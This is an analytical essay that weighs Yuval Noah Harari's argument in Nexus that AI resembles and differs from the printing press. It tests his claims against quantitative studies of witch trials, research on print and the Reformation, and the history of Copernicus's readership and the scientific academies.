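# Yuval Noah Harari's comparison of AI with the printing press in Nexus

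## What Harari argues and the view of information he rejects

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He trained as a medievalist and became famous with *Sapiens*, a one-volume history of the human species published in Hebrew in 2011 and in English in 2014. His books have sold over 55 million copies, according to Penguin's author page, *Yuval Noah Harari*. He published *Nexus*, a history of information networks from the Stone Age to AI, on 10 September 2024, according to The Manila Times (2024). By an information network, Harari means a group of people, documents or machines held together by the information they exchange, such as a church, a state or a social media platform. In *Nexus*, he uses printing both as a warning about AI and as a contrast with it. He writes that the early modern witch hunts offer "stark warnings" about giving AI more control,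 and then that history also shows how AI differs fundamentally from printing presses. These are separate claims, and evidence for the first does not support the second.

Harari's case about printing mostly concerns the roughly two centuries between Johannes Gutenberg's press and the founding of the Royal Society. Gutenberg was printing with movable metal type in Mainz by about 1450. The *Malleus Maleficarum* ("Hammer of Witches"), a Latin manual for finding and prosecuting witches, written mainly by the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer, was first printed in 1486. Martin Luther issued his ninety-five theses in 1517, the usual starting date for the Reformation. Nicolaus Copernicus's book placing the sun at the centre of the planets' motions followed in 1543. The first scientific academies came later, with the Accademia dei Lincei in Rome in 1603 and the Royal Society in London in 1660.

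### Three views of information

Harari rejects what he calls the naive view of information. As he describes it in the prologue, this view holds that enough information leads to truth, and truth leads to both power and wisdom. He gives the example of medicine, in which drug companies and health services gather data on pathogens, discover what causes a disease, develop better medicines and make wiser decisions about using them. If this view is right, networks that rest on delusion should be rare and should eventually lose to better-informed rivals.

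The naive view also implies that the cure for bad information is more information. One doctor with one patient may miss the cause of an epidemic, but thousands of doctors with data on millions of patients will probably find it. If the doctors conspire to hide it, open records will let journalists expose them. Harari extends the same reasoning to values. Someone who holds the naive view expects racists to give up their racism once they have learned enough biology and history. This step from truth to wisdom looks like the weakest in the argument, and Harari himself identifies the problem. Scientists who discover a new pathogen can make a vaccine or a biological weapon, and their data will not determine which.

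In the populist view, information leads directly to power without first leading to truth, and the question to ask about any statement is whose privileges it serves. Harari attributes this view to Donald Trump, Jair Bolsonaro and the QAnon movement, and finds earlier versions in Karl Marx and Michel Foucault. He objects that the view undermines itself, because populists who accuse everyone of lying for power give no reason to exempt themselves. Some populists respond to this problem by telling people to trust only their own research. But no individual can assemble a record of the earth's climate, so following that advice means giving up on the truth about it. Other populists trust scripture or a leader instead.

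Harari's own position lies between the two. He defines information as whatever connects different points into a network, and says that most of it does not represent reality. Truth, for him, is an accurate representation of certain aspects of reality, and producing it takes special effort. Astrology is one of his examples of information that connects people without representing reality accurately. Roman emperors consulted astrologers, Roman law made it a capital offence to cast a reigning emperor's horoscope, and the astrology market was worth $12.8 billion in 2021. Accurate information can also connect people, as when some 600 million watched pictures of the moon landing in July 1969 and felt a common pride. But people who watch a video falsely denying the landing can form a cohesive group too. Unlike the populists, Harari still insists that there is one reality and that some accounts of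 it are truer than others.

Harari defines information broadly enough to include music and DNA, which can be neither true nor false, so it follows almost immediately that most information is not truth. An enthusiast for the internet could accept that without changing their view of the internet. The disagreement is over whether the better of two rival accounts, such as two explanations of an epidemic, tends to win acceptance when both circulate freely. Harari needs a separate argument to settle that question.

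### Why he expects truth to lose

Harari gave the argument most fully in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Nathan Gardels for the magazine Noema. He argues that truth takes effort to establish, is complicated and is often painful, while fiction can be as easy, simple and pleasing as its author likes. A historian of the Roman Empire may spend ten years learning Latin, Greek and how to read inscriptions, and must then work out whether a given inscription by Augustus is propaganda or a mistake. Someone inventing a story about Rome can write down the first thing that comes to mind. The Roman Republic fell for many reasons, but a story that blames loose sexual morals needs only one. Harari also says that an Israeli politician who told voters the whole truth about the conflict with the Palestinians would certainly lose the election.

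From this Harari concluded, in the interview, that if people just flood the world with information, "truth is bound to lose", so universities, newspapers and courts have to give truth an advantage by doing the work of finding and promoting it. The book makes a milder claim, which seems easier to defend, that without such steps a rise in the amount and speed of information is "likely to swamp" truthful accounts.

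Even the milder claim leaves out what happens to people who act on an account. Harari compares only how hard an account is to produce and how pleasant it is to hear. He partly concedes this to Gardels, saying that a network that ignores reality completely will collapse and that a state that ignores physics will build a bomb that does not explode. Where errors show up quickly, truth has an advantage that does not depend on how hard it is to produce. Harari's reasoning is much stronger where errors show up slowly or never, as with an accusation of witchcraft. The witch hunts still fit his scheme imperfectly, because a secret conspiracy of witches is hardly a pleasing idea, though it is simple and gives people someone to blame.

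Harari is also pessimistic because he thinks large networks need order as well as truth and usually put order first. He says nuclear physicists in Iran, Israel and the Soviet Union took their orders from experts in theology or ideology. A shared story can hold millions of people together without being accurate, and in *Nexus* he describes Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union as exceptionally strong networks with exceptionally deluded ideas. A defender of the naive view can reply that both regimes are gone. Harari answers that the Axis came close to winning in late 1941 and early 1942, and that the liberal democracies' later victory now looks temporary. The Axis's near victory is some evidence for his view, but the claim that the democracies' victory is temporary is a forecast.

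Harari grants that the naive view has sometimes been right, and his main example is child mortality. Johann Wolfgang von Goethe was one of seven siblings and had five children of his own. Only three of those twelve children reached adulthood. Rhesus disease, a blood-group incompatibility between mother and child, probably killed four of Goethe's children. Its mortality rate was about 50 per cent in the 1790s and is below 2 per cent today. Around 1797, about half of German children reached fifteen. By 2020 the share was 99.5 per cent in Germany and 95.6 per cent worldwide. Harari writes that this improvement would have been impossible without collecting, analysing and sharing huge amounts of medical data, and that here the naive view "proved to be correct".

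Harari may concede more here than he needs to. The figures are good evidence that medicine needed the information, but not that information was enough, because hospitals, researchers and journals spent two centuries sorting sound medical claims from unsound ones. The example fits Harari's own view at least as well as the view he is conceding to.

### The argument in five steps

Harari spreads the argument about printing and AI over several chapters and does not number its parts. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows:

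1. Printing multiplied the information in circulation in Europe.
2. Witch-hunting and religious conflict gained from this before science did.
3. Science advanced through institutions that selected and checked claims.
4. AI multiplies information again, and it also makes decisions, which a press cannot do.
5. AI therefore needs institutions with self-correcting mechanisms, that is, standing procedures for finding and repairing their own errors, such as peer criticism or elections.

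Even if witch-hunters benefited from print before scientists did, that order alone does not show that the press caused the witch hunts. The claim about the order could also be wrong or exaggerated, and scientists could still have needed institutions to check what they printed.

The conclusion relies on both Harari's comparison of AI with print and his contrast between them, and the contrast weakens the comparison. The history of academies and journals is a guide to what people should build now to the extent that AI resembles the press. It is a poorer guide to the extent that AI is an agent rather than a tool like the press, because those institutions grew up around books, which do nothing until somebody reads them.

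Harari also argues that strong self-correcting mechanisms can destabilise a network from within, so competition cannot be relied on to produce institutions that have them. The Catholic Church, his example of an institution with weak mechanisms, has been perhaps the most successful institution in history, and he suggests the weakness may have helped. His argument therefore ends with a call to build self-correcting institutions deliberately.

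### The reviews and the charge of a straw man

Reviewers disagreed widely about the book. Book Marks, a site that collects reviews, excerpts eight, ranging from "an important and timely must-read" to a complaint that *Nexus* is *Sapiens* again with a "generic AI jeremiad padded out". In *Yuval Noah Harari's Apocalyptic Vision*, a review for The Atlantic, the historian Daniel Immerwahr (2024) compared Harari to Silicon Valley's ideal chatbot, which raids libraries and reduces history to bullet points. He also faulted Harari for offering no specific solutions, and The Week quotes his review as calling *Nexus* Harari's "grimmest work yet". The New York Times, as reproduced in the blog post *New Book*, found "two separate books, neither brief", but also called the result a useful primer. Harari's reason for dwelling on the dangers of AI is that its makers have advertised the benefits enough,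 to which Robyn Arianrhod replied in Australian Book Review that the flaws have had plenty of publicity too. Reason's *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari* called the story entertaining but said it "doesn't withstand much scrutiny". In *The Doom Nexus*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2025) attributed the book's alarm about AI to "shallow scholarship". The Listener, a New Zealand magazine, ranked it among the worst books on whether AI threatens humanity.

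In a 2024 review for the Guardian, Steven Poole objected that the naive view shifts in the course of the book, and that almost nobody believes its strong form.

Harari describes the naive view of information differently in different places. In the prologue, it is a causal chain from information to wisdom. Two pages later, its "core tenet" is a value judgement, that information is essentially good and more of it is better. In the first chapter, it defines information as an attempt to represent reality, and in the interview with Gardels, it equates information with truth. These are different claims, since a librarian could believe that more information is generally good while knowing that many of the books on the shelves are wrong. Harari also allows that people who hold the naive view know about honest mistakes and deliberate lies, and that they regard more information as the answer to "most"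 problems and as a partial remedy for disputes about values. With those qualifications, it is no longer obvious what is naive about the view.

The people and companies Harari quotes do not seem to hold the strong form of the view he rejects, which is that enough information reliably produces truth and wisdom with no further help. The weak form is that more information tends to help, on balance and over time. Ronald Reagan predicted in June 1989 that the microchip would bring down totalitarian control, which is a claim about censors losing power. Barack Obama told an audience in Shanghai in November 2009 that societies grow stronger as information flows more freely. Neither was saying that information produces truth on its own. Mark Zuckerberg said that Facebook's goal was to "help promote understanding", which is a hope. Google's mission is to organise the world's information, and organising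 means selecting and ranking, so the company is unlikely to have thought that information alone was enough.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil comes closer to the view Harari rejects. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he cites the printing press as evidence that information technology sets off a "virtuous circle" in literacy, health, wealth and democracy. But he also analyses the dangers of AI at length, as Harari acknowledges. The only plainly strong statement of the view in the collection is an 1858 editorial in The New Englander, which declared it impossible for old prejudices and hostilities to survive the telegraph.

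Harari also names Louis Brandeis, the US Supreme Court justice associated with the idea that the remedy for false speech is more speech. In Harari's paraphrase, free discussion is "bound to" expose falsehoods in the long term. Brandeis was more careful in his Whitney v. California opinion (1927), where he recommended more speech "if there be time to expose through discussion the falsehood and fallacies". That condition makes his view a case of the weak form.

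Bill Gates provides the best evidence against Poole. In an endorsement printed in the paperback, he says that Harari makes fun of people like Gates himself, who "saw more information as always a good thing", and that Harari is right and Gates was wrong. The word "always" makes this a strong admission, and the co-founder of Microsoft is just the sort of person Harari had in mind. But the endorsement has words cut from the middle, and such cuts can remove qualifications. The same pages quote the Guardian as calling Harari "a superb narrative writer", while the full sentence on Book Marks limits the praise to times when he is not in a "mode of oracular pontification". Gates's admission is also about whether information is good, and a person can think it always is without believing that it turns into truth on its own.

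Poole therefore seems mostly right about the strong form, that more information always brings truth. But plenty of people believe the weak form, that it does so on balance and over time. Harari's claim that a flood of information swamps the truth contradicts this too, so the objection does limited harm to his argument. It does mean that he needs more evidence. A single witch panic spread by print would be enough to refute the strong form, but to refute the weak form he has to show that print caused much of the harm and that the later gains in knowledge came from something other than print.

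## Whether printing spread witch-hunts and religious war

Between about 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted some 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. Harari's account of print's role in this centres on Heinrich Kramer, who had mixed success as a witch-hunter before he published anything. In 1484 Kramer advised on an investigation at Ravensburg, in southern Germany, that ended with the execution of two women for causing strange weather and plague. Soon afterwards he lost a case at Innsbruck. According to Paul Ham, in *The Hammer of Witches*, Kramer stayed in town to contest the verdict until the bishop, Georg Golser, expelled him for insanity and for an infatuation with the defendant. He went back to Cologne and wrote the *Malleus Maleficarum*.

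### Kramer's manual and Harari's use of it

The *Malleus Maleficarum*, as published by Standard Ebooks, has three parts. In the first, Kramer cites Aristotle, Augustine and Aquinas to show that witchcraft is a real and lasting danger. In the second, he describes what witches do and how to counter it, and in the third, he gives procedures for accusing and trying them. The idea that witches had made pacts with the devil and conspired against Christian society was older than the press, but few people other than theologians and inquisitors knew of it. Kramer wrote for secular judges. He told them that prosecution was their duty, and he approved of torture, hearsay evidence and indefinite detention, which courts ordinarily forbade.

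Kramer borrowed much of the book's authority. TheCollector's *Inside the Malleus Maleficarum the Book That Fueled Witch Hunts* points out that he used a papal bull of 1484 as a preface, which the pope had not intended. He added an approval from the theologians at Cologne, and later editions carried the name of Jacob Sprenger, a professor there who probably wrote none of it. This complicates any account in which print simply let a crank bypass the gatekeepers, because a magistrate who opened the book found their approval in its first pages.

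According to the reading notes in Wink's *Information has no essential link to truth*, Harari calls the *Malleus* an international bestseller and contrasts it with Copernicus's book, which sold badly. The *Malleus* did well by the standards of the time. Printers issued 28 editions by 1650, when most books had only one, and more than 800 copies survive. But it made up no more than 0.39 per cent of the titles published between 1450 and 1650 in any of the nine cities that printed it. Fourie, in *What is an Incunabulum?*, estimates that European presses produced about 20 million volumes in the first fifty years and almost 200 million in the next century. At a thousand copies an edition, which is only a guess, the *Malleus* would account for 28,000 of them. Low sales would not rule out a large effect on witch-hunts, since a manual for judges can do great harm with few readers.

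Harari explains how a society comes to hunt imaginary criminals through what he calls an intersubjective reality, something that exists because many people share a story about it, as money does. In Wink's summary, stories, books and a bureaucracy together made witches real in this sense. The bureaucracy included the chaplain who had summoned Kramer to Ravensburg. He obtained a recommendation from Rome as a notary for inquisitions, moved to a better post at nearby Isny, and promoted a hunt in the bishopric of Konstanz that killed dozens. Later rulers appointed specialists with titles such as *Hexenkommissar* (witch commissioner). In the 1580s and early 1590s, hunters around Trier killed hundreds of people, including about 500 in the small territory of St Maximin, a fifth of its population. As ProSocial World recounts, new tales of child witches, rich witches and large sabbaths then spread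 from Trier across Europe and shaped accusations elsewhere. Rumours and ambitious officials did not depend on the press, though the *Malleus* gave the officials a common procedure.

Harari is more careful in the book than in conversation about whether print caused the witch hunts. According to Wink, Harari argues in *Nexus* that print accelerated both the hunts and the scientific revolution but caused neither. In an interview on the transcript site Coconote, Harari said that for almost 200 years the main effects of print on Europe were wars of religion, witch hunts "and things like that". The claim in the book requires only that print brought the hunts to more places, or sooner, while the claim in the interview puts them among its main effects. The book's claim is the one worth testing. The press certainly did not start the trials, because a modest number took place in the western Alps and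 eastern France from about 1400, half a century before Gutenberg.

Other writers had drawn the parallel before Harari. According to Literary Review, Niall Ferguson's *The Square and the Tower* (2017) identified the era after Gutenberg and our own as the two periods in which networks mattered most. Penguin's page for the book casts "the computer in the role of the printing press". Ferguson's television series covered the Reformation, seventeenth-century witch-hunting and social media, according to WQED's *Niall Ferguson’s Networld*. Ferguson began his review of *Nexus* with a joke that history does not repeat itself but some historians do, and Harari's comparison did partly repeat Ferguson's.

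### Editions, neighbours and first trials

Kerice Doten-Snitker and colleagues (2024) carried out the main quantitative test in *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt*. They propose that magistrates learned a new theory of witchcraft from books but hesitated to hold trials, which were costly and risky, until they saw neighbouring towns do so. They assembled data on 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire from 1400 to 1679, though their statistical models stop at 1650, where their catalogue of early printed books ends. Their trial records come from *Witch Trials*, by the economists Peter Leeson and Jacob Russ (2017), who explain the hunts differently.

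The researchers estimated each city's odds of holding its first witch trial in a given year, and dropped the city from the sample after that trial. They counted the editions of the *Malleus* from the previous ten years, first as a total and then with more weight on editions from nearby cities. They did the same with the number of people on trial and with battles between Catholics and Protestants, and they controlled for trade links, weather and forms of government. The table converts their coefficients into odds ratios. Each row shows how much an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds, so a value of 1 means no effect.

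| Measure, previous ten years | Odds of a first trial multiplied by | 89% interval |
|---|---|---|
| *Malleus* editions, anywhere | 1.30 | 1.03 to 1.73 |
| *Malleus* editions, weighted by nearness | 0.88 | 0.63 to 1.07 |
| People on trial, anywhere | 0.35 | 0.23 to 0.52 |
| People on trial, weighted by nearness | 3.42 | 2.53 to 4.66 |
| Religious battles, anywhere | 3.60 | 2.08 to 6.30 |
| Religious battles, weighted by nearness | 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.45 |

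The odds that a city would start holding witch trials were about 30 per cent higher when nearly three editions had appeared in the past decade than when about one had. Only about a quarter of the cities ever held a trial, so a city's chance of starting in any given year was around one in a thousand, and a 30 per cent increase raises it to only 1.3 in a thousand. The estimate is imprecise, and the more usual 95 per cent interval would probably reach zero. Doten-Snitker and colleagues call the association modest. They suspect it would be stronger if measured by copies sold, but nobody has those figures. The India Forum (2025) nevertheless cited the study as evidence of "a sharp rise in witch trials whenever new editions" of the *Malleus* or similar texts appeared.

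The result for distance fits the print explanation less well. The researchers expected cities close to a place of publication to be more likely to start trials, but they found no such relationship. They reply, reasonably, that books travel well and their contents don't change on the way. But without an effect of distance, the evidence for print depends on timing. The plain count of editions is the same for every city in a given year, so anything else that rose and fell across central Europe along with those editions could produce the same association. The researchers control for some such things, including battles and earlier trials, but cannot control for everything that changed from one decade to the next.

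Trials in neighbouring cities mattered much more. An increase of one standard deviation in nearby prosecutions more than tripled the odds that a city would begin its own trials, although the plain and weighted measures overlap heavily and are best read in pairs. Cities with many trade connections were also more likely to begin trials. The odds were 82 per cent lower in the Hanseatic League, a merchant-run trading alliance, than elsewhere, but almost six times as high in the self-governing free and imperial cities. Merchant rule may not fully explain the League's lower odds, because its cities mostly lay far from the places that published the *Malleus*. Unusual weather in the growing season, a popular explanation for the hunts, made no detectable difference.

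The study also measures only whether a city began hunting witches, not how many people it killed. It leaves out villages and small towns, where much of the persecution took place. It is therefore evidence about how witch-hunting spread among cities, but it does little to explain why Würzburg or Bamberg killed so many people.

### The fifty-year gap

The witch-hunts did not follow the first editions of the *Malleus*, as they should have if the book had set them off directly. *Heinrich Kramer (1430-1505) and Malleus Malleficarum* lists thirteen printings between 1486 and 1520, none for the next half-century, and another sixteen between 1574 and 1669. Leeson and Russ found almost no trials around 1500, when many of the early editions had already appeared. Trials began to increase in the 1520s and rose steeply from about 1555, when the book had not been printed for more than thirty years. The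 hunt at Wiesensteig, one of the first large ones, took place in 1562 and 1563. Sixty per cent of all prosecutions fell between 1560 and 1630.

Doten-Snitker and colleagues argue that the *Malleus* took time to influence trials. Nuremberg's city council was consulting it by 1489, and by the 1520s it was the standard work on witchcraft in central European libraries. In 1532 the emperor Charles V's new criminal code made harmful magic a capital offence. When the researchers changed the ten-year window to five and twenty years, they found no immediate relationship with trials, which they took as a sign that people needed time to absorb the book. This is plausible, and officials at Trier did use the *Malleus* to justify their trials in the early 1580s. But an explanation that allows for delays of fifty or seventy years is hard to refute, and a ten-year count of editions does little to test it.

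The second run of editions raises the opposite difficulty, that the hunts may have created demand for the book. By 1574 trials had been increasing for about twenty years, and a printer could expect buyers. Doten-Snitker and colleagues reply that only five of the nine cities that printed the *Malleus* had trials, and three of those five had none after 1489. But printers sold across a region, so a printer in a city without trials could supply judges elsewhere. The reply addresses local demand and does not rule out regional demand, which matters more because the measured effect of the book rests on timing across the whole region.

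### Churches in competition

The *Malleus* plays no important part in Leeson and Russ's explanation of the hunts. Belief in witches was common in the Middle Ages, and in 1258 Pope Alexander IV had to issue a ruling to prevent prosecutions. They argue that the sixteenth century differed because the Catholic Church had a rival. Where it could no longer crush Protestants by force, both sides had to win people over, and prosecuting witches advertised a church's power to protect the public from Satan. Leeson and Russ compare this to American political parties, which campaign hardest in states that either could win.

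They gathered records of 43,240 people on trial in 21 countries between 1300 and 1850, and measured religious competition using a list of 424 battles from Europe's wars of religion. Comparing countries decade by decade from 1500 to 1699, they found that each additional battle was associated with about 8 per cent more people on trial. The figure fell to about 3 per cent once they allowed for lasting differences between countries and for changes common to all countries in each decade. Battles in later decades did not predict trials in earlier ones. If they had, it would have meant that something else was driving both. As in the study of cities, weather had no significant effect.

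The timing fits them better than it fits the *Malleus*. Trials began to rise soon after Luther's ninety-five theses, surged around 1555, when the Peace of Augsburg made Lutheranism legal in the Empire, and declined around 1650, after the Peace of Westphalia had fixed which territory belonged to which church. Some local evidence also fits. At Christmas 1628, Protestants at Wertheim asked their count for more prosecutions because Catholic Bamberg and Würzburg were already "beginning to uproot this weed".

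But battles are a crude measure of competition for believers, and on their own they account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the number of people on trial. The Netherlands had 54 battles but only 369 people on trial, while Switzerland had four battles and 9,796 people on trial. Switzerland was bitterly divided by religion, so the theory may still hold there even though battles are a poor measure of the competition. Doten-Snitker and colleagues also found that cities near the fighting were less likely to begin trials, even though trials began more often in decades with many battles. They suggest that religious upheaval may have produced both the wars and the hunts. Leeson and Russ acknowledge that most historians who mention religious rivalry dismiss it as a major cause.

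Doten-Snitker and colleagues argue that magistrates before 1500 lacked the idea of a satanic conspiracy as an urgent threat, whereas Leeson and Russ think the public had wanted prosecutions all along and magistrates had no motive to pursue them. The petition from Wertheim fits either explanation. Both could be partly right if the manual gave a method to rulers who had their own reasons to use it. On this evidence, the *Malleus* probably contributed to the spread of trials, but its effect looks small beside that of nearby trials or religious conflict. This is compatible with the word "accelerated" in Harari's premise, but gives little support to the claim that witch hunts were among the main effects of print.

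### From print to Reformation, and from Reformation to war

The evidence that print helped the Reformation is considerably better. Luther called printing "God's highest and ultimate gift of grace". In *Printing and Protestants* (2014), the economist Jared Rubin estimated that cities with at least one press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Printers may have settled in towns that would have turned Protestant anyway, so Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz, where printing began, to estimate the effect of the press. Cities nearer Mainz tended to get presses earlier. If distance from Mainz affected religion only through the press, the differences in religion that it predicts can be attributed to printing.

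That assumption is open to question, since cities near Mainz were also closer to the German heartland of the revolt against Rome. The size of the estimated effect also depends on the method. In an earlier draft, Rubin (2011) estimated 57.4 percentage points for cities of the Holy Roman Empire within ten miles of a press, with weaker effects across Western Europe. Other studies also link printing to the Reformation. Towns with early public clocks, and so with skilled craftsmen, tended to get presses early. Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini accounted for this in *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform* and still found that the press influenced the adoption of Protestantism. In Naked Capitalism's *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015), the economists Dittmar and Seabold reported that, among more than 190 cities and towns, those with more competing printing firms on the eve of the Reformation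 went on to produce more Protestant books and pamphlets.

None of these studies measures war. Rubin measures a city's religion in 1600, and a city could turn Protestant without a battle. Europeans had also fought religious wars before Gutenberg, including the thirteenth-century crusade against the Cathars in southern France and the wars against the Hussites in Bohemia in the 1420s. Print may have mattered because it let dissent take hold in too many places at once for the Church to suppress. After that, much depended on rulers. Charles V banned Luther's writings in 1521, but many German princes ignored him. The Peace of Augsburg then allowed each prince to choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his territory, and princes tried to convert their neighbours' lands. Ninety per cent of the battles that Leeson and Russ collected took place between 1550 and 1650, long after Luther's first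 pamphlets. Printing continued after a treaty about territory ended the wars.

If presses helped Protestantism to spread, and competition between churches led to trials, then print contributed to the witch hunts even where nobody had read Kramer. This would strengthen Harari's claim that print did harm, but weaken the lesson he takes from it, that an unregulated information market may "prioritize outrage over truth", because the damage would have come from the end of a religious monopoly, whether or not Protestant pamphlets were more accurate than Catholic ones. Italy is a useful comparison because it had few Protestants but plenty of presses, and Venice was one of the largest printing centres in Europe. Leeson and Russ found records of 604 people tried for witchcraft in Italy, which had a population of about 12 million, and 16,474 in Germany, which had about as many inhabitants.

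## Whether printing or institutions made modern science

Harari argues that institutions explain the eventual success of science, since print spread delusions as readily as discoveries. In a 2024 interview with Walter Isaacson for the television programme Amanpour and Company, he called it a myth that Gutenberg's press gave Europe the scientific revolution. He said that almost 200 years separated the two, and that in that time publishers learned that nobody would buy Copernicus's calculations about the planets, while a manual about a satanic conspiracy sold very well. He compared these publishers to social media companies chasing "user engagement". Europe still lacked costly institutions that would separate reliable information from the rest.

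In *Nexus*, Harari uses the term "curation institutions" for bodies that select and check what is published. According to Wink, Harari's examples are the Royal Society, the French Academy of Sciences (1666), the early journals and the encyclopaedia, but not the universities.

### The book nobody read

Harari told Isaacson that "almost nobody read" Copernicus or Galileo. The novelist Arthur Koestler had called Copernicus's *On the Revolutions of the Heavenly Spheres* "the book that nobody read" in *The Sleepwalkers* (1959), a history of early astronomy. Owen Gingerich, an astronomer and historian at Harvard, spent about thirty years investigating whether Koestler was right.

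Harvard Magazine's *The Copernicus Quest* (2003) describes how Gingerich began his survey. In October 1970 he and another historian, Jerry Ravetz, tried to list the book's likely sixteenth-century readers and gave up after nine names. Soon afterwards, at the Royal Observatory in Edinburgh, Gingerich opened a first edition with notes in the margins throughout. The initials on the binding and the handwriting belonged to Erasmus Reinhold, the leading mathematical astronomer of the mid-sixteenth century. Reinhold was already among the nine, so this copy alone did not refute Koestler. Gingerich decided to look at every copy he could find.

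Gingerich's census, published in 2002, describes 276 copies of the first edition and 325 of the second, which came out in 1566. He estimated from the time the printer had available that the first edition ran to 400 or 500 copies, and he put the second at 500 to 550. If he is right, between 57 and 67 per cent of all the copies still exist. Many have detailed notes by astronomers, and Gingerich concluded that Koestler was wrong. The historian J. L. Heilbron, in *The Book Nobody Read*, a review for the London Review of Books, thought the existence of a second edition should have been enough to discredit Koestler's idea.

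The census supports Harari about sales, since about a thousand copies in two editions is very few beside the 28 editions of the *Malleus*. It contradicts him about readers, at least among astronomers. Notes in the margins show only that somebody read that copy, and a copy without notes may still have been read, so the census can't give a count of readers. But it is enough to rule out "almost nobody" among people who could follow the mathematics.

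### Why a thousand copies could be enough

Copernicus told the pope in his dedication that "astronomy is written for astronomers," and more than 90 per cent of his book is technical astronomy. Oxford University Press's *A Copernican eye-opener* (2016) suggests that so few people were upset by the book because it was difficult. The influence of such a book depends on whether the few hundred people able to use it can get a copy.

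Gingerich found that many of them did. Students also copied their teachers' notes into their own books, often across university and national boundaries. Gingerich called this network of teachers and pupils an "invisible college". Reinhold corrected some of Copernicus's calculations and in 1551 published the first planetary tables based on the new system, although he did not believe the earth moved.

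Paul Wittich, a travelling mathematician, annotated four copies of Copernicus's book so thoroughly that historians first took the notes for those of Tycho Brahe, the Danish astronomer. One copy contains diagrams, dated 1578, that move from Copernicus's arrangement towards one in which the planets circle the sun while the sun circles the earth. Wittich stayed at Tycho's observatory in 1580, and Tycho published a system of this kind in 1588. After Wittich died, Tycho tried hard to buy his library, and eventually got three of the four copies. Johannes Kepler, who became Tycho's assistant, also owned a copy, and in 1609 he recast Copernicus's system with elliptical orbits.

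Kepler's own books are an even better example of influence without wide readership. According to UCLA's *Rationalization of Print*, a chapter of a coursebook on the history of the book, they were not widely read, and Galileo is said to have ignored them. Yet they strongly influenced Isaac Newton. A manual for judges and a treatise for astronomers both have their effect through a small number of expert readers, so Harari's comparison of sales is a poor measure of either book's influence.

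Copernicus is also an unusually favourable example for Harari. Galileo's *Starry Messenger* (1610), a report of what he had seen through a telescope, made him a celebrity, so the remark to Isaacson is wrong about Galileo. Andreas Vesalius's anatomy, which had detailed woodcuts of dissected bodies, came out in the same year as Copernicus's book and became the standard medical work in the West. Robyn Arianrhod's general complaint in *Australian Book Review* that Harari sometimes cherry-picks seems fair here.

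None of this shows that a free market in books favours the better account. Gingerich's findings partly support Harari, since the invisible college did much of what he wants institutions to do. Its members picked out a difficult book, checked its arithmetic and taught others to use it. But they did this a century before the Royal Society, and several taught at universities, which Harari leaves out of his list. Reinhold was a professor at Wittenberg, and Kepler's teacher Michael Maestlin taught at Tübingen.

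### What the academies added

Harari's case for scientific institutions rests on self-correction as well as selection. In passages that Bajaj copies out in *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, Harari writes that these institutions actively look for their own errors and that scientists build careers by exposing past mistakes. His example is the chemist Dan Shechtman, who reported quasicrystals, a kind of crystal that textbooks ruled out. Shechtman had to leave his laboratory, and Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel prizes, told a conference that there were no quasicrystals, "just quasi-scientists". Shechtman won a Nobel prize in 2011. Harari grants that scientists are as biased as anyone else, but argues that with enough evidence an unorthodox theory often becomes the consensus within a few decades.

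This is a plausible account of how science works now, but the dates count against it as an account of how science began. Copernicus, Vesalius, Tycho, Kepler and Galileo had all published their main discoveries before 1660. The Accademia dei Lincei was older, but Galileo joined it in 1611, a year after *The Starry Messenger*. The academies may have made science faster and more durable, but they did not start it. Harari's delay of almost 200 years also depends on dating the scientific revolution from its "flowering". The delay is about ninety years if the revolution is dated from 1543.

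Reason's review objects instead that Harari treats curation institutions that "reward skepticism and innovation" as the defining feature of science, when the real features are open inquiry, intense debate and the use of evidence to settle disputes. The review points out that a faculty of moral philosophers would fit Harari's description, yet moral philosophy makes no objective progress. This example shows that the quoted description is too broad. But Arianrhod reports that Harari also says science corrects itself through peer review and the replication of experiments. Philosophers review one another's work, but they have no experiments to replicate. Harari can therefore answer the objection, but experiments then explain at least as much of science's progress as institutions do.

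The Roman Inquisition is a harder case for Harari. Ada Palmer, a Renaissance historian at the University of Chicago, discussed it in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird* (2026). She said that after Galileo's trial, the inquisitors felt a duty to verify the books sent to them for censorship, so they repeated the mechanical experiments the books described. She credits the historian Daniele Macuglia with finding that they ran the most extensive experimental laboratory in Europe in the late seventeenth century.

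The inquisitors were therefore selecting, checking and replicating, which is most of what Harari requires of a curation institution. He can reply that they could not question the doctrines they were protecting, and that a self-correcting mechanism must be able to correct the institution's own beliefs. That seems right, but it makes curation less important to his theory than self-correction. An institution with the power to select ideas can also suppress them, so someone must be able to overrule it.

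Print helped here in a way that no academy could, because censors in Rome could not recall copies that were already all over Europe or stop a Dutch printer from making more. In 1616 the Inquisition suspended Copernicus's book until it was corrected, and in 1620 it issued the corrections. Gingerich found from the surviving copies that very few owners had thoroughly blotted out the offending passages, and that almost all Catholics outside Italy had ignored the order. Galileo later smuggled manuscripts to a publisher in Holland in a diplomatic pouch.

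### Whether science needed the press

Poole's strongest objection in his Guardian review is that each generation of scientists needs the results of earlier ones, and print made those results widely available.

There is good evidence that printing helped science. By the middle of the sixteenth century, almost all surviving classical writing on nature was in print. A summary of Ptolemy's astronomy by the German mathematician Regiomontanus, printed in 1496, helped Copernicus with his calculations. Palmer gives the example of Lucretius, the Roman poet who argued that everything consists of atoms. When a book-hunter rediscovered his poem in the early fifteenth century, perhaps two dozen people could read it. By 1600 there had been thirty printed editions, which she estimates had 30,000 readers, and printers had added notes explaining the difficult words so that an ordinary medical student could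 follow it.

Poole and Harari can both be right. Poole shows at most that science could not have grown without print, while Harari denies that print was enough to make it grow. Poole's argument would refute the claim that print contributed nothing to science, but *Nexus* grants that print accelerated science as well as the witch hunts.

A press is of little use to science if the people making discoveries prefer to keep them secret. Leonardo da Vinci lived his whole adult life in the age of print, yet he published none of his discoveries and wrote his notes in mirror writing. Palmer thinks he wanted later ages to marvel at his work and fail to reproduce it. In the early seventeenth century, the English philosopher Francis Bacon urged investigators to do the opposite and share their results for everyone's benefit.

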